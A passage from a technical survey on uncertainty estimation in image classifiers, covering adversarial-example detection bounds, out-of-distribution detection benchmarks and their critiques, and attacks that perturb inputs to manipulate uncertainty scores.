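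Here FPR is the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags, FNR is the share of attacked images it misses, and $R$ is the classifier's error rate on clean images. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector might flag 5% of clean images and miss 10% of attacks at 8/255, on a network with a 5% error rate. If those rates hold against every possible attack, the system is at least 80% robust, which implies a classifier with 80% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at the time of Tramèr's paper, so even these modest-looking detection rates would have implied a record. An AUROC alone gives no such bound, so the check can't be applied to Smith and Gal's results.

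Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. One was reported to reach 75% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of length 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that length. The 14 include the detectors from Feinman and colleagues and from *Feature Squeezing*. Many of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treats their results as worst-case estimates, though some may have been meant to cover only the attacks tested. Read that way, the results give little evidence about how the detectors would perform against an attacker who adapts.

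The theorem allows a network's uncertainty to detect attacked images that the network misclassifies. The robust classifier is the detector combined with the search, and the original network may be easy to fool. Gal and Smith's ideal Bayesian network would be an example, if it exists, because an attack can change its answer only to an uncertain one. Tramèr's construction would also turn such a network into a robust classifier, which is a reason to doubt that ordinary Bayesian training produces anything close to it.

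### Whether to flag a perturbed image or classify it

Kopetzki and colleagues argue that high uncertainty is not the right response to an adversarial image. People set the standard for image classification, and a person shown a slightly perturbed image of a frog still sees a frog. Since the change has no meaning, in their view, a good model should give the same answer as before and be no less certain of it.

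The argument is sound for a model that can classify attacked images correctly, but even the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified more than half of them. When a model would be wrong, abstaining usually does less harm than making a confident error.

Abstaining may also protect against larger perturbations. Tramèr proves a converse to the theorem, showing that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects an input if any point within $\varepsilon/2$ of it would receive a different class. This requires another search that takes a lot of compute, and it also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust. Still, it doubles the distance within which the system avoids accepting a wrong answer. Results for certified defences, which have mathematical guarantees, fit this relation closely. On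 CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier Tramèr cites was 39% robust at 4/255, and a certified detector was 37% robust at 8/255.

Kopetzki and colleagues' argument also assumes that the change is too small to matter. One detector that Tramèr examined was claimed to be robust to MNIST perturbations of length 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. A perturbation that large can turn one digit into another or into something between the two. No single label is right for all of those images, and a model should be uncertain about some of them.

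It is better for uncertainty to follow the chance of error than to follow whether someone has tampered with the image, but the usual detection test doesn't measure this. A model that classified every perturbed image correctly, with the same confidence as before, would have an ASA of 100% but would appear to fail the test, with an AUROC of 0.5 for telling attacked images from clean ones. Conversely, on MNIST at a radius of 1, PriorNet separated attacked from clean digits with an AUC-PR of 96.7%, yet it still classified 93.9% of the attacked digits correctly, so a system that acted on those scores would have rejected mostly correct answers.

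## Whether OOD detection measures epistemic uncertainty

Tests with unfamiliar images avoid two difficulties of adversarial tests. Nobody has searched for images that fool the model, and if the images show none of its classes, the model has no correct answer to give. Researchers therefore often use these tests to judge epistemic uncertainty in particular, but disagree about whether a good score shows that the uncertainty estimate is sound.

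### The standard test and its current results

One example is the November 2026 benchmark in *probly*, where Hofman and colleagues compared a plain network with 23 other methods. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with each method and then tested it as follows.

1. Take the ImageNet test images and an unfamiliar dataset, and discard images at random from the larger set until the two are the same size.
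2. Resize and process both sets in the same way.
3. Compute the epistemic uncertainty of every image, using the measure that the method's designers proposed.
4. Calculate the AUROC for ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones, and average it over three runs.

They used two near and two far datasets. The near ones were SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from classes that are easy to confuse with ImageNet's, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images that people checked individually to make sure none contained an ImageNet class. The far ones were Textures, which shows surfaces and patterns, and iNaturalist, which shows plants and animals. For CIFAR-10 they used a smaller network and five unfamiliar datasets, including Textures. The table gives AUROC values for some of the methods.

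| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
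| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| EDL (evidential) | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| PostNet (evidential) | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

The two credal methods perform best. A credal method outputs a range of class probabilities that are plausible given the training data, rather than a single set, and a wider range means more epistemic uncertainty. Both build this range from several trained networks, so they are closely related to the ensemble. The Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, does about as well as the ensemble on ImageNet but worse than the plain network on CIFAR-10.

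EDL and PostNet are evidential, or Dirichlet-based, models. Both score below the plain network in every column, and PostNet is only slightly better than chance on ImageNet.

The differences among the better methods are small compared with what the plain network already achieves. On the near datasets for ImageNet, an ensemble of networks gains less than one point over a single network. Temperature scaling gains slightly more, although it adds no information about which other models are plausible. Hofman and colleagues say that calibration methods like this one can capture only aleatoric uncertainty. On these datasets, the test therefore hardly distinguishes a method that measures disagreement between models from one that can't. It separates the two better on the near datasets for CIFAR-10, where the ensemble gains 2.9 points and temperature scaling only 0.2.

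The labels "near" and "far" also don't reliably indicate difficulty. The ensemble scored 0.717 on SSB-hard but 0.849 on NINCO, which is higher than its score on either far dataset. The near average therefore combines scores from a hard dataset and the easiest of the four.

Researchers adopted this test mainly because it requires knowing only which dataset each image came from, whereas computing the regret requires the image's true class probabilities. The test also seems naturally linked to epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues call an input from a source absent from the model's training data "the prototypical case of ignorance".

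### Uncertainty about the label and unfamiliarity

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues (2025), argues against treating OOD detection as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels applies, whereas an OOD detector has to determine whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. A network trained to tell cars from trucks needs only features that separate the two, and a dog may share the ones typical of trucks. Li and colleagues trained a small network on these two CIFAR-10 classes and found that it classified dogs as trucks with the same range of confidence as it did real trucks.

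The mismatch causes errors in both directions. Familiar images can have high uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Five ImageNet models were more uncertain about these photographs than about others. When the familiar images were all of this kind, the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD dataset, was only about 0.6.

This result counts against total uncertainty more than against epistemic uncertainty. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse is ambiguous, and more training data wouldn't change that, so its high uncertainty should be aleatoric. The scores in this experiment came from the output of a single network and couldn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information might do better, as it did for Smith and Gal's ambiguous digits, but the experiment didn't test it.

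Unfamiliar images with low uncertainty are a more serious problem. Yucen Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models on three unfamiliar datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images. With the largest class probability as the score, the models accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar images on average. Three other scores, including entropy, also averaged over 60%. A random score would accept 95%, so these scores help somewhat in distinguishing unfamiliar images from ImageNet images.

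The share varied widely around this average, from 31% to 86% depending on the model, dataset and score. The largest model, pretrained on a huge collection of internet images, accepted between 45% and 56% of ImageNet-OOD images, compared with more than 83% for the small ResNet-18.

They found similar failures with text. The language model BART had been trained on the MultiNLI dataset to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same threshold, it accepted at least 95% of examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions. For QNLI, a dataset based on questions about Wikipedia articles, the paper's text gives over 92%, but its table gives 83% to 88%.

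SNLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI, so this is a covariate shift, and a model that still classifies the SNLI pairs correctly should have low uncertainty. The SNLI figure is no better than random scores would achieve, but it counts as evidence against the uncertainty estimate only if the model gets many of the accepted examples wrong.

The critique is stronger for new classes, because the classifier may never have learned the features that would reveal them. To measure this, Yucen Li and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on the network's features to tell ImageNet images from unfamiliar ones. Ordinary detectors aren't trained on both kinds of images. Even with this advantage and features from the largest model, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. They call this error irreducible for any detector that uses the same features.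 That claim is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't. But the result does suggest that part of the problem lies in the features and that no uncertainty measure computed from them would fix it.

### Whether epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data

Even if these experiments used the wrong kind of uncertainty, a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not always detect unfamiliar inputs. Yucen Li and colleagues argue this from a limiting case. As the amount of familiar training data grows, the posterior narrows to a single model. Epistemic uncertainty is then zero everywhere, including on unfamiliar inputs, so it can't distinguish them from familiar ones.

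The argument needs an assumption about the model. Familiar data must determine what the model does on unfamiliar inputs as well. This holds for some models, and a simple one shows why. Suppose a two-class model computes fixed features $\phi(x)$ and multiplies them by weights $w$ to get the log-odds $w^\top \phi(x)$ of class 1. With $n$ training examples, the posterior variance of the log-odds is approximately

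$$\mathrm{Var}\big[w^\top \phi(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \phi(x)^\top F^{-1} \phi(x)$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how much one training example reveals about the weights on average. When the variance is small, the mutual information is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)$ times this variance, where $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1. Both shrink in proportion to $1/n$ at every input, familiar or not.

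In this model, epistemic uncertainty disappears in the limit of infinite data. For any finite amount of data, however, the factor $1/n$ is the same for all inputs, so it doesn't affect their order. The AUROC of mutual information therefore settles at a fixed value, which may be good or bad, instead of falling to chance. The epistemic part of total uncertainty, by contrast, becomes too small to matter next to the aleatoric part, so the score approaches that of a single network.

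Yucen Li and colleagues illustrate their argument with a model of this kind. They trained a linear layer on fixed features from an ImageNet network to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation for the posterior. With more training data, detection got worse and approached the performance of the single best-fitting model. But they plot the largest class probability in the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty, so the illustration doesn't show that the ranking by mutual information gets worse.

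The argument fails altogether if familiar data leave part of the model undetermined. Suppose the model has two features and the second is always zero in the training data. The training data then contain no information about its weight $w_2$, so the posterior for $w_2$ stays equal to the prior no matter how much of this data the model sees. An unfamiliar input with features $(0, 3)$ has log-odds $3w_2$, so the model's uncertainty about it depends entirely on the prior.

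| Prior standard deviation of $w_2$ | Mutual information at the unfamiliar input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |

No amount of familiar data changes either number. The limiting argument is therefore correct only when the data completely determine the model, and a deep network with millions of weights is probably closer to being underdetermined.

### How the prior shapes the result

Two years before the critique, *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) distinguished statistical uncertainty, which comes from having a limited number of familiar examples, from OOD uncertainty, which comes from having no examples in some region. More familiar data reduces statistical uncertainty, but OOD uncertainty can remain large even with infinitely many familiar examples, because networks that agree on all of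 them can still differ elsewhere.

Common methods find few of these differing networks, which de Mathelin and colleagues attribute to ordinary training practice. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and small random starting weights both keep the weights near zero. In the two-feature example, weight decay would shrink $w_2$ to zero in every member of an ensemble, so the members would agree at the unfamiliar input without any evidence. In a Bayesian network, a Gaussian prior centred on zero has much the same effect. Researchers also tend to choose settings by the likelihood of held-out familiar data, which doesn't measure how uncertain the model is elsewhere.

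The effect appears on a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The networks in an ensemble all divided the plane in roughly the same way, and so did the networks sampled with Monte Carlo dropout. Neither method produced any uncertainty in two corners of the plane that contained no training data.

Their remedy is to learn the widest distribution of weights $q(w)$ that still fits the data:

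$$\min_q \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[L(w)\big] - \lambda\, H[q]$$

Here $L$ is the average training loss, $H[q]$ is the entropy of the weight distribution, and $\lambda$ sets how much the entropy counts. Weights that strongly affect the training loss stay close to their best values, while the others can vary widely. According to the paper's analysis, the spread of a weight is inversely proportional to how strongly the training data activate the unit it multiplies, so $w_2$ would vary the most. The method ranked among the top three in every configuration of an OOD benchmark with more than thirty competitors.

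That result makes it plausible that standard methods miss real disagreement between models that fit the data. It doesn't show that the new uncertainty values are correct, because the method deliberately increases disagreement wherever there are no data, and the benchmark rewards this. De Mathelin and colleagues also present a variant that limits how quickly the function can change, which makes uncertainty rise more gradually outside the training data. In their one-dimensional example, both versions have almost the same uncertainty as an ensemble and as dropout on familiar inputs, so one can't tell from those inputs which of the four is right. The choice depends on what one assumes about the function where there are no data.

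An OOD detection score therefore depends on these assumptions as well as on how well the method approximates the posterior. If two Bayesian networks have different priors, the one with the worse posterior approximation could still detect OOD inputs better.

New classes are a deeper problem because the direct definition of epistemic uncertainty, as regret, doesn't apply to them. De Mathelin and colleagues assume that every possible input has a true distribution of labels, including inputs far from the training data. This holds for a street at night but not for a shoe shown to a digit classifier. Regret is the model's expected loss minus the lowest achievable loss, and neither is defined for an input with no correct label. One can still calculate how much plausible networks disagree about the shoe, but there is no true value to compare the result with.

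### Good scores without disagreement between models

If OOD detection measured epistemic uncertainty, a method that doesn't represent it should do badly. The evidential models' poor ImageNet results seem to fit this prediction, and Hofman and colleagues take them as support for earlier criticism of these models. However, the same models score between 0.84 and 0.89 on CIFAR-10, and those scores would look respectable on their own.

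Evidential models use one set of weights, and as Ulmer and colleagues note, this rules out measuring epistemic uncertainty through a posterior over weights. The spread of the output distribution has to take its place, but ordinary training doesn't tie that spread to the amount of data. EDL trains on the squared error between the one-hot label $y$ and class probabilities $\pi$ drawn from its Dirichlet distribution. If $\bar\pi$ is the mean of the distribution, the expected error is

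$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\pi - y\|^2 = \|\bar\pi - y\|^2 + \sum_k \frac{\bar\pi_k (1 - \bar\pi_k)}{\alpha_0 + 1}$$

The first term depends only on the mean prediction, while the second always falls as the precision $\alpha_0$ grows, however many similar images the model has seen. Without a penalty, training would therefore push the distribution towards a single point. EDL prevents this with a penalty that pulls towards a flat distribution, so the final precision depends on how strong the designers made that penalty. The precision may still be lower for unfamiliar images, which is all the OOD test requires. This argument doesn't apply to PostNet, whose precision comes from an estimate of the density of the training data.

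Active learning offers a second test of the same estimates. A model starts with a few labelled examples and repeatedly requests labels for the inputs about which it is most uncertain. If its epistemic uncertainty shows where it lacks data, it should learn faster than it would from randomly chosen inputs. In the CIFAR-10 runs of the *probly* benchmark, accuracy averaged over the rounds was 79.4% for a plain network with random choices, 79.5% for PostNet and only 62.2% for EDL. EDL's estimate detected the far datasets for CIFAR-10 fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but did not seem to help it choose data. But some of the accuracy gap could come from EDL learning poorly from few labels, which would lower its accuracy whichever inputs it chose.

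A credal method gives a cleaner example. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, start from one trained network and add a constant $t$ to the raw score of class $k$ for every input. They increase or decrease $t$ until the likelihood of the training data falls to a set fraction of its original value. The two extreme values of $t$ determine the highest and lowest plausible probability of the class. If the network originally gave the class a probability of $p_k$, the shifted probability is

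$$\frac{p_k\, e^{t}}{p_k\, e^{t} + 1 - p_k}$$

The limits on $t$ are the same for every input, so the range depends only on $p_k$. With limits of −0.1 and 0.1, a probability of 0.5 becomes a range from 0.475 to 0.525, while 0.99 becomes a range from about 0.989 to 0.991. An ambiguous photograph and an unfamiliar one get identical ranges if the network gave them the same class probabilities. The "epistemic" uncertainty therefore contains no information beyond the softmax output of a single network.

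This method can still do well on the OOD test. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026), it had an AUROC of 0.86 on CIFAR-100 and 0.91 on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset. The plain network in *probly* had similar scores. A score in this range therefore shows only that the softmax output differs between the familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

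The same method did far worse in *probly*, averaging 0.62 on the near datasets for CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on the far ones. This gap between the studies is several times larger than the differences between the leading methods. Both studies used a ResNet-18 and three runs, and they share some researchers. Different settings or a different way of turning the ranges into one number might explain the gap.

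### Keeping the test with a caveat

Löhr and colleagues cite the critique but still use the test. They argue that their method, CreWare, is less exposed to the problem because it compares each input directly with the training data, but they don't claim to resolve the problem.

The method gives every training image a weight between 0 and 1, according to how similar its features are to those of the new image. The sum of these weights is the evidence $e(x)$, and the weighted shares of the classes form an estimate $\hat p$. The credal set then contains every distribution $p$ that satisfies

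$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e(x)}$$

With little evidence, the limit is loose and the set is large. Suppose that in a two-class problem, $\alpha$ is 0.95 and the estimate for one class is 0.9. If the evidence is 100, the plausible probabilities for that class run from about 0.89 to 0.91. If the evidence is 0.1, they run from about 0.42 to almost 1.

CreWare beat six other credal methods on all four unfamiliar datasets, with AUROC values from 0.93 to 0.98. On CIFAR-100, for example, it scored 0.931 and the best competitor 0.918. This is a reasonable reply to the criticism that uncertainty concerns only the label, but the other half of the critique still applies. Yucen Li and colleagues argue that distance between features is also the wrong quantity, because the network may not have learned features that distinguish the unfamiliar class. When they trained a network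 on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs almost completely overlapped those of cats, and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of only 0.54. CreWare would presumably find plenty of evidence for "cat" in images of dogs.

The critique also applies to training on unfamiliar examples. In outlier exposure, a network learns to give equal class probabilities on a set of outside images. This improved detection on most of the new-class datasets that Yucen Li and colleagues tried, but not on MNIST, which looks very different from the outside images. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under covariate shifts such as blur and noise, a drop that the detection benchmark alone wouldn't have shown.

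Pretraining can also raise detection scores simply because the network has already seen the test images. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that some networks are trained on before they are fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. Detection improved sharply for these networks, while their accuracy hardly changed.

### A different measure for each task

Another response is to stop treating OOD detection as a general test of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, from December 2025, Hofman and colleagues argue that each task needs its own measure. They compare three measures of epistemic uncertainty, each from a different loss function. The logarithmic loss gives mutual information. Squared error gives the variance of the predicted probabilities. The zero-one loss, which counts only whether the predicted class is right, gives a measure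 of how far the models disagree about the most likely class:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_k p_k(w) - p_{\hat y}(w)\Big]$$

Here $p_k(w)$ is the probability that the model with weights $w$ gives to class $k$, and $\hat y$ is the class with the highest average probability across models. Two invented cases, each with three models and two classes, show how the measures differ.

| Probability of class A in each model | Mutual information | Squared error | Zero-one |
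|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.127 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.033 |

In the upper row, all three models predict class A, so the zero-one measure is zero even though their confidence varies widely. In the lower row, the models assign nearly the same probabilities but predict different classes.

Mutual information was best for OOD detection in all nine combinations of three methods and three unfamiliar datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset. It beat the squared-error measure by only 0.4 to 1.3 points of AUROC and the zero-one measure by 4 to 13 points. The zero-one measure did best in active learning, which aims to find images whose label would settle a disagreement.

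They prove that total uncertainty is the right measure for selective prediction. Confident errors count most in the average over rejection rates, so the average is lowest when the model rejects inputs with the highest expected loss first. The model's own estimate of that expected loss is its total uncertainty under the same loss function. Papers that use selective accuracy to judge an epistemic measure therefore test it on a task it isn't suited for.

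Some of the *probly* results don't fit this account. Selective accuracy counts wrong classes, so the zero-one version of total uncertainty should have ranked ImageNet predictions best. It did so for three of eight methods but was the worst of the three versions for the other five. The proof assumes that a model's estimate of its expected loss is accurate, which may not be true of real networks.

The case for epistemic uncertainty in active learning also looks weaker. On one tabular dataset, an ensemble averaged 78% accuracy when examples were chosen by its epistemic uncertainty and 86% when they were chosen by its total uncertainty, while a plain network with randomly chosen examples averaged 87.5%. The benchmark didn't include the zero-one measure there, so this doesn't directly test the earlier claim.

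Hofman and colleagues also cite Yucen Li and colleagues, and caution that the AUROC depends on the particular shift as well as the uncertainty measure, so mutual information may lead only on the datasets they used. This is a sensible concession, but it means the test is of little use for deciding which method represents epistemic uncertainty best, because the answer depends on both the measure and the data. On NINCO, with the same networks and images each time, the Laplace approximation beat the ensemble by 87.0 to 84.9 with mutual information, lost by 75.8 to 78.7 with squared error, and won by 80.9 to 78.0 with the zero-one measure.

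## OOD detection when the inputs are perturbed

The OOD scores above come from unaltered images. An attacker who alters them only has to change the uncertainty, not the predicted class, which is easy. After a small perturbation, Bayesian networks that had separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers fairly well almost always gave the house numbers lower uncertainty.

### Disguising unfamiliar inputs and making familiar ones look strange

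An uncertainty attack on an OOD detector can go in two directions. If $s(x)$ is the uncertainty score and $\varepsilon$ the perturbation budget, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} s(x + \delta) \;\text{ for an unfamiliar } x, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} s(x + \delta) \;\text{ for a familiar } x$$

The first attack makes a shoe look like an ordinary digit to a digit classifier, and the second makes an ordinary digit look out-of-distribution. PGD can approximate either attack by following the gradient of $s$ instead of that of the classification loss.

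The two attacks do different kinds of harm. Suppose a hospital's model sends doubtful scans to a doctor. If someone disguises a scan of the wrong body part, the model accepts it and raises fewer alarms, so the staff have no reason to suspect anything. If someone makes ordinary scans look strange to the model, the doctor gets many false alarms, which waste time but which people notice.

Disguising an out-of-distribution input is easier than producing a wrong label and low uncertainty together, as PGD+ has to do. To fool a classifier about a picture of a 3, the attacker has to make it confident in a different class. No class is correct for a picture of a shoe, so the attacker can choose whichever of the ten is easiest to reach. The attacker also doesn't need labels, because they already know that a shoe isn't a digit. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, by contrast, required knowing which predictions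 were mistakes.

For a single network with raw scores $z_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, the slope of the entropy $H$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the slopes of entropy with respect to the class scores are −0.17, 0.05 and 0.12, so an attack that lowers entropy raises the first score and lowers the other two. Once a class is ahead, the attack tends to widen its lead. If the probabilities are exactly even, every slope is zero and the attack has no gradient to follow. The attacker can avoid this by picking any class $c$ and minimising $-\log p_c$, which is a label attack aimed at that class. A model that seems to resist an entropy attack should also be tested against this version.

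### Bayesian networks under attack

Feng and colleagues tested the first direction on the same kinds of Bayesian network they had used for adversarial examples. They paired each training dataset with an unfamiliar one: FashionMNIST for MNIST, MNIST for FashionMNIST, and SVHN for CIFAR-10. Each test set was half familiar and half unfamiliar, and every prediction on an unfamiliar image counted as an error. They attacked only the unfamiliar half, using FGSM or 40 steps of PGD to lower its total uncertainty. The table gives average selective accuracy (ASA) in percent.

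| Dataset and method | No attack | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 83.9 | 83.7 | 61.0 | 47.2 |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.9 | 83.8 | 55.2 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, variational | 83.9 | 83.8 | 48.2 | 18.0 |
| MNIST, function-space | 84.1 | 84.2 | 60.0 | 15.5 |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 77.6 | 79.0 | 61.9 | 45.1 |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 77.1 | 78.3 | 40.5 | 21.4 |
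| FashionMNIST, variational | 75.3 | 76.7 | 46.5 | 16.8 |
| FashionMNIST, function-space | 76.8 | 80.0 | 28.9 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.5 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, variational | 79.2 | 78.3 | 73.0 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 80.5 | 80.7 | 78.2 | 15.2 |

On CIFAR-10, ASA fell from about 80% to about 15%, close to the lowest possible value. An operator who rejected the most uncertain half of the inputs would throw out nearly all the CIFAR-10 photographs and keep the images of house numbers.

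These scores are easier to interpret than the ones for adversarial examples because the attack doesn't change the network's accuracy. It perturbs only the unfamiliar half of the images, where every prediction already counted as wrong, so accuracy before rejection stays just under 50%. The whole drop in the scores comes from the order in which the network rejects the images.

FGSM lowered the CIFAR-10 scores by only two to six points. Feng and colleagues say it is too weak to reverse the ranking, but their own FashionMNIST results contradict this. The dropout and function-space networks scored 40.5% and 28.9% there, below the roughly 46% expected from a random ranking. FGSM harmed these two methods less on MNIST, even though it could change each pixel three times as much, so the perturbation budget doesn't explain the difference between datasets.

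Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again held up best, scoring 47.2% on MNIST and 45.1% on FashionMNIST. Feng and colleagues describe this as worse than random rejection, which they score at 50%. But the network misclassifies some familiar images, so random rejection would score 49.6% on MNIST and 46.2% on FashionMNIST. The network's scores are only slightly lower, and the gaps are about as large as the reported spread of the results. The attack seems to have removed the useful information from this network's uncertainty, whereas it reversed the ranking for the other methods. This fits the idea that better inference preserves some real disagreement between models, although the doubts about how well the sampler had converged apply here too.

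### Dirichlet-based models and very small perturbations

Kopetzki and colleagues tested both directions at several attack sizes, using PGD on the differential entropy of their four Dirichlet-based models. They attacked either the familiar CIFAR-10 images or the unfamiliar SVHN images, never both at once. The table shows the AUC-PR in percent for telling the two datasets apart. With the CIFAR-10 images as the positives, a random ranking scores 27.8% and a completely reversed one scores 15.4%.

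| Model and images attacked | No attack | Radius 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet, familiar | 81.8 | 64.3 | 47.2 | 22.4 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| PostNet, unfamiliar | 81.8 | 60.5 | 40.7 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 18.1 |
| PriorNet, familiar | 54.4 | 40.1 | 30.0 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| PriorNet, unfamiliar | 54.4 | 40.7 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 |
| DDNet, familiar | 82.8 | 71.4 | 59.2 | 28.9 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
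| DDNet, unfamiliar | 82.8 | 72.0 | 57.2 | 20.8 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| EvNet, familiar | 80.3 | 62.4 | 45.4 | 21.7 | 17.9 | 15.6 |
| EvNet, unfamiliar | 80.3 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 21.0 |

At a radius of 0.5, six of the eight scores are below chance. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by only about 2.3 of 256 brightness levels. Even at a radius of 0.1, or about half a level per value, every model lost between 11 and 22 points. Rounding might undo the smallest of these perturbations, as it might with Galil and El-Yaniv's attack.

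The two directions can do different amounts of damage. At a radius of 0.5, EvNet withstood attacks on unfamiliar images better than attacks on familiar ones, and DDNet did the opposite. The ranking of these two models therefore depends on which direction a comparison uses.

PriorNet had the lowest score without an attack, even though it is the only one of the four models trained on out-of-distribution images. Those images came from CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like CIFAR-10's and nothing like house numbers.

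On the motor-current measurements, large perturbations again harmed PostNet less than small ones. Some motor conditions were left out of training to serve as unfamiliar data. When these unfamiliar inputs were attacked, PostNet's score fell from 74.5% to 32.1% at a radius of 0.5, but rose to 99.4% at a radius of 4. The larger radius still allows the smaller perturbations, so the 99.4% shows only that PGD failed to find the harmful ones.

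### Attacking the whole predictive distribution

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, by Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, takes a more general approach. The attacker chooses a target prediction and then looks for a perturbation that moves the model's averaged prediction $\bar p(x')$ towards it. One version of the attack minimises the squared distance to the target. The other treats the target as a full distribution $q$ and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

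$$\min_{\|x' - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \bar p(x')\big)$$

The target $q$ gives all ten classes the same probability when the attack tries to make a digit look out-of-distribution. When the attack tries to make a letter look like a digit, $q$ puts all its probability on one class $c$. The divergence then becomes $-\log \bar p_c(x')$, so this is again a label attack aimed at class $c$. In regression, attacking the whole distribution can change the spread of the prediction as well as its mean. In classification, the averaged class probabilities are the whole distribution, so both versions of the attack target the same ten numbers and differ only in how they measure distance.

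Arce and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on MNIST by variational inference and used notMNIST letters as the unfamiliar images. The squared-distance and divergence versions of the attack lowered the entropy of the letters about equally well, but the divergence version raised the entropy of digits more effectively. This is probably because a network is usually very confident about an ordinary digit, which makes the gradient of the squared distance with respect to the logits almost zero. For a single network, the corresponding gradient of the divergence is $p_k - 0.1$, or about 0.9 for the leading class. These attacks take steps in proportion to the gradient, so a tiny gradient slows them down.

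Perturbations with a Euclidean length of 0.5 made entropy nearly useless for separating digits from letters. This change is small, averaging under five brightness levels per pixel if spread evenly, and the MNIST budget in Feng and colleagues' experiments allows changes almost 17 times as long. Perturbing a balanced set of digits and letters also sharply reduced accuracy on the most confident predictions at every rejection rate. However, the network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, so the experiment illustrates the method better than it measures how vulnerable realistic models are.

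### Which direction does more damage

Arce and colleagues found it easier to raise the entropy of digits than to lower the entropy of letters. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) mostly found the reverse on photographs in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. They attacked several common OOD scores computed from single ResNet-18 networks, using 40 steps of PGD, and averaged the results over six unfamiliar datasets. The table gives AUROC in percent for two of the scores: the largest class probability and a generalised form of entropy.

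| Familiar dataset and score | Familiar attacked, 2/255 | Unfamiliar attacked, 2/255 | Familiar attacked, 8/255 | Unfamiliar attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest probability | 68.4 | 57.8 | 27.9 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, generalised entropy | 72.0 | 56.9 | 26.0 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, largest probability | 49.7 | 43.1 | 18.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, generalised entropy | 49.9 | 47.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

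On CIFAR-10, perturbing out-of-distribution images to look in-distribution hurt detection far more than the reverse. On CIFAR-100 at the larger perturbation budget, the two attacks were almost equally effective against generalised entropy. There doesn't seem to be a general rule about their relative strength, so a test needs both.

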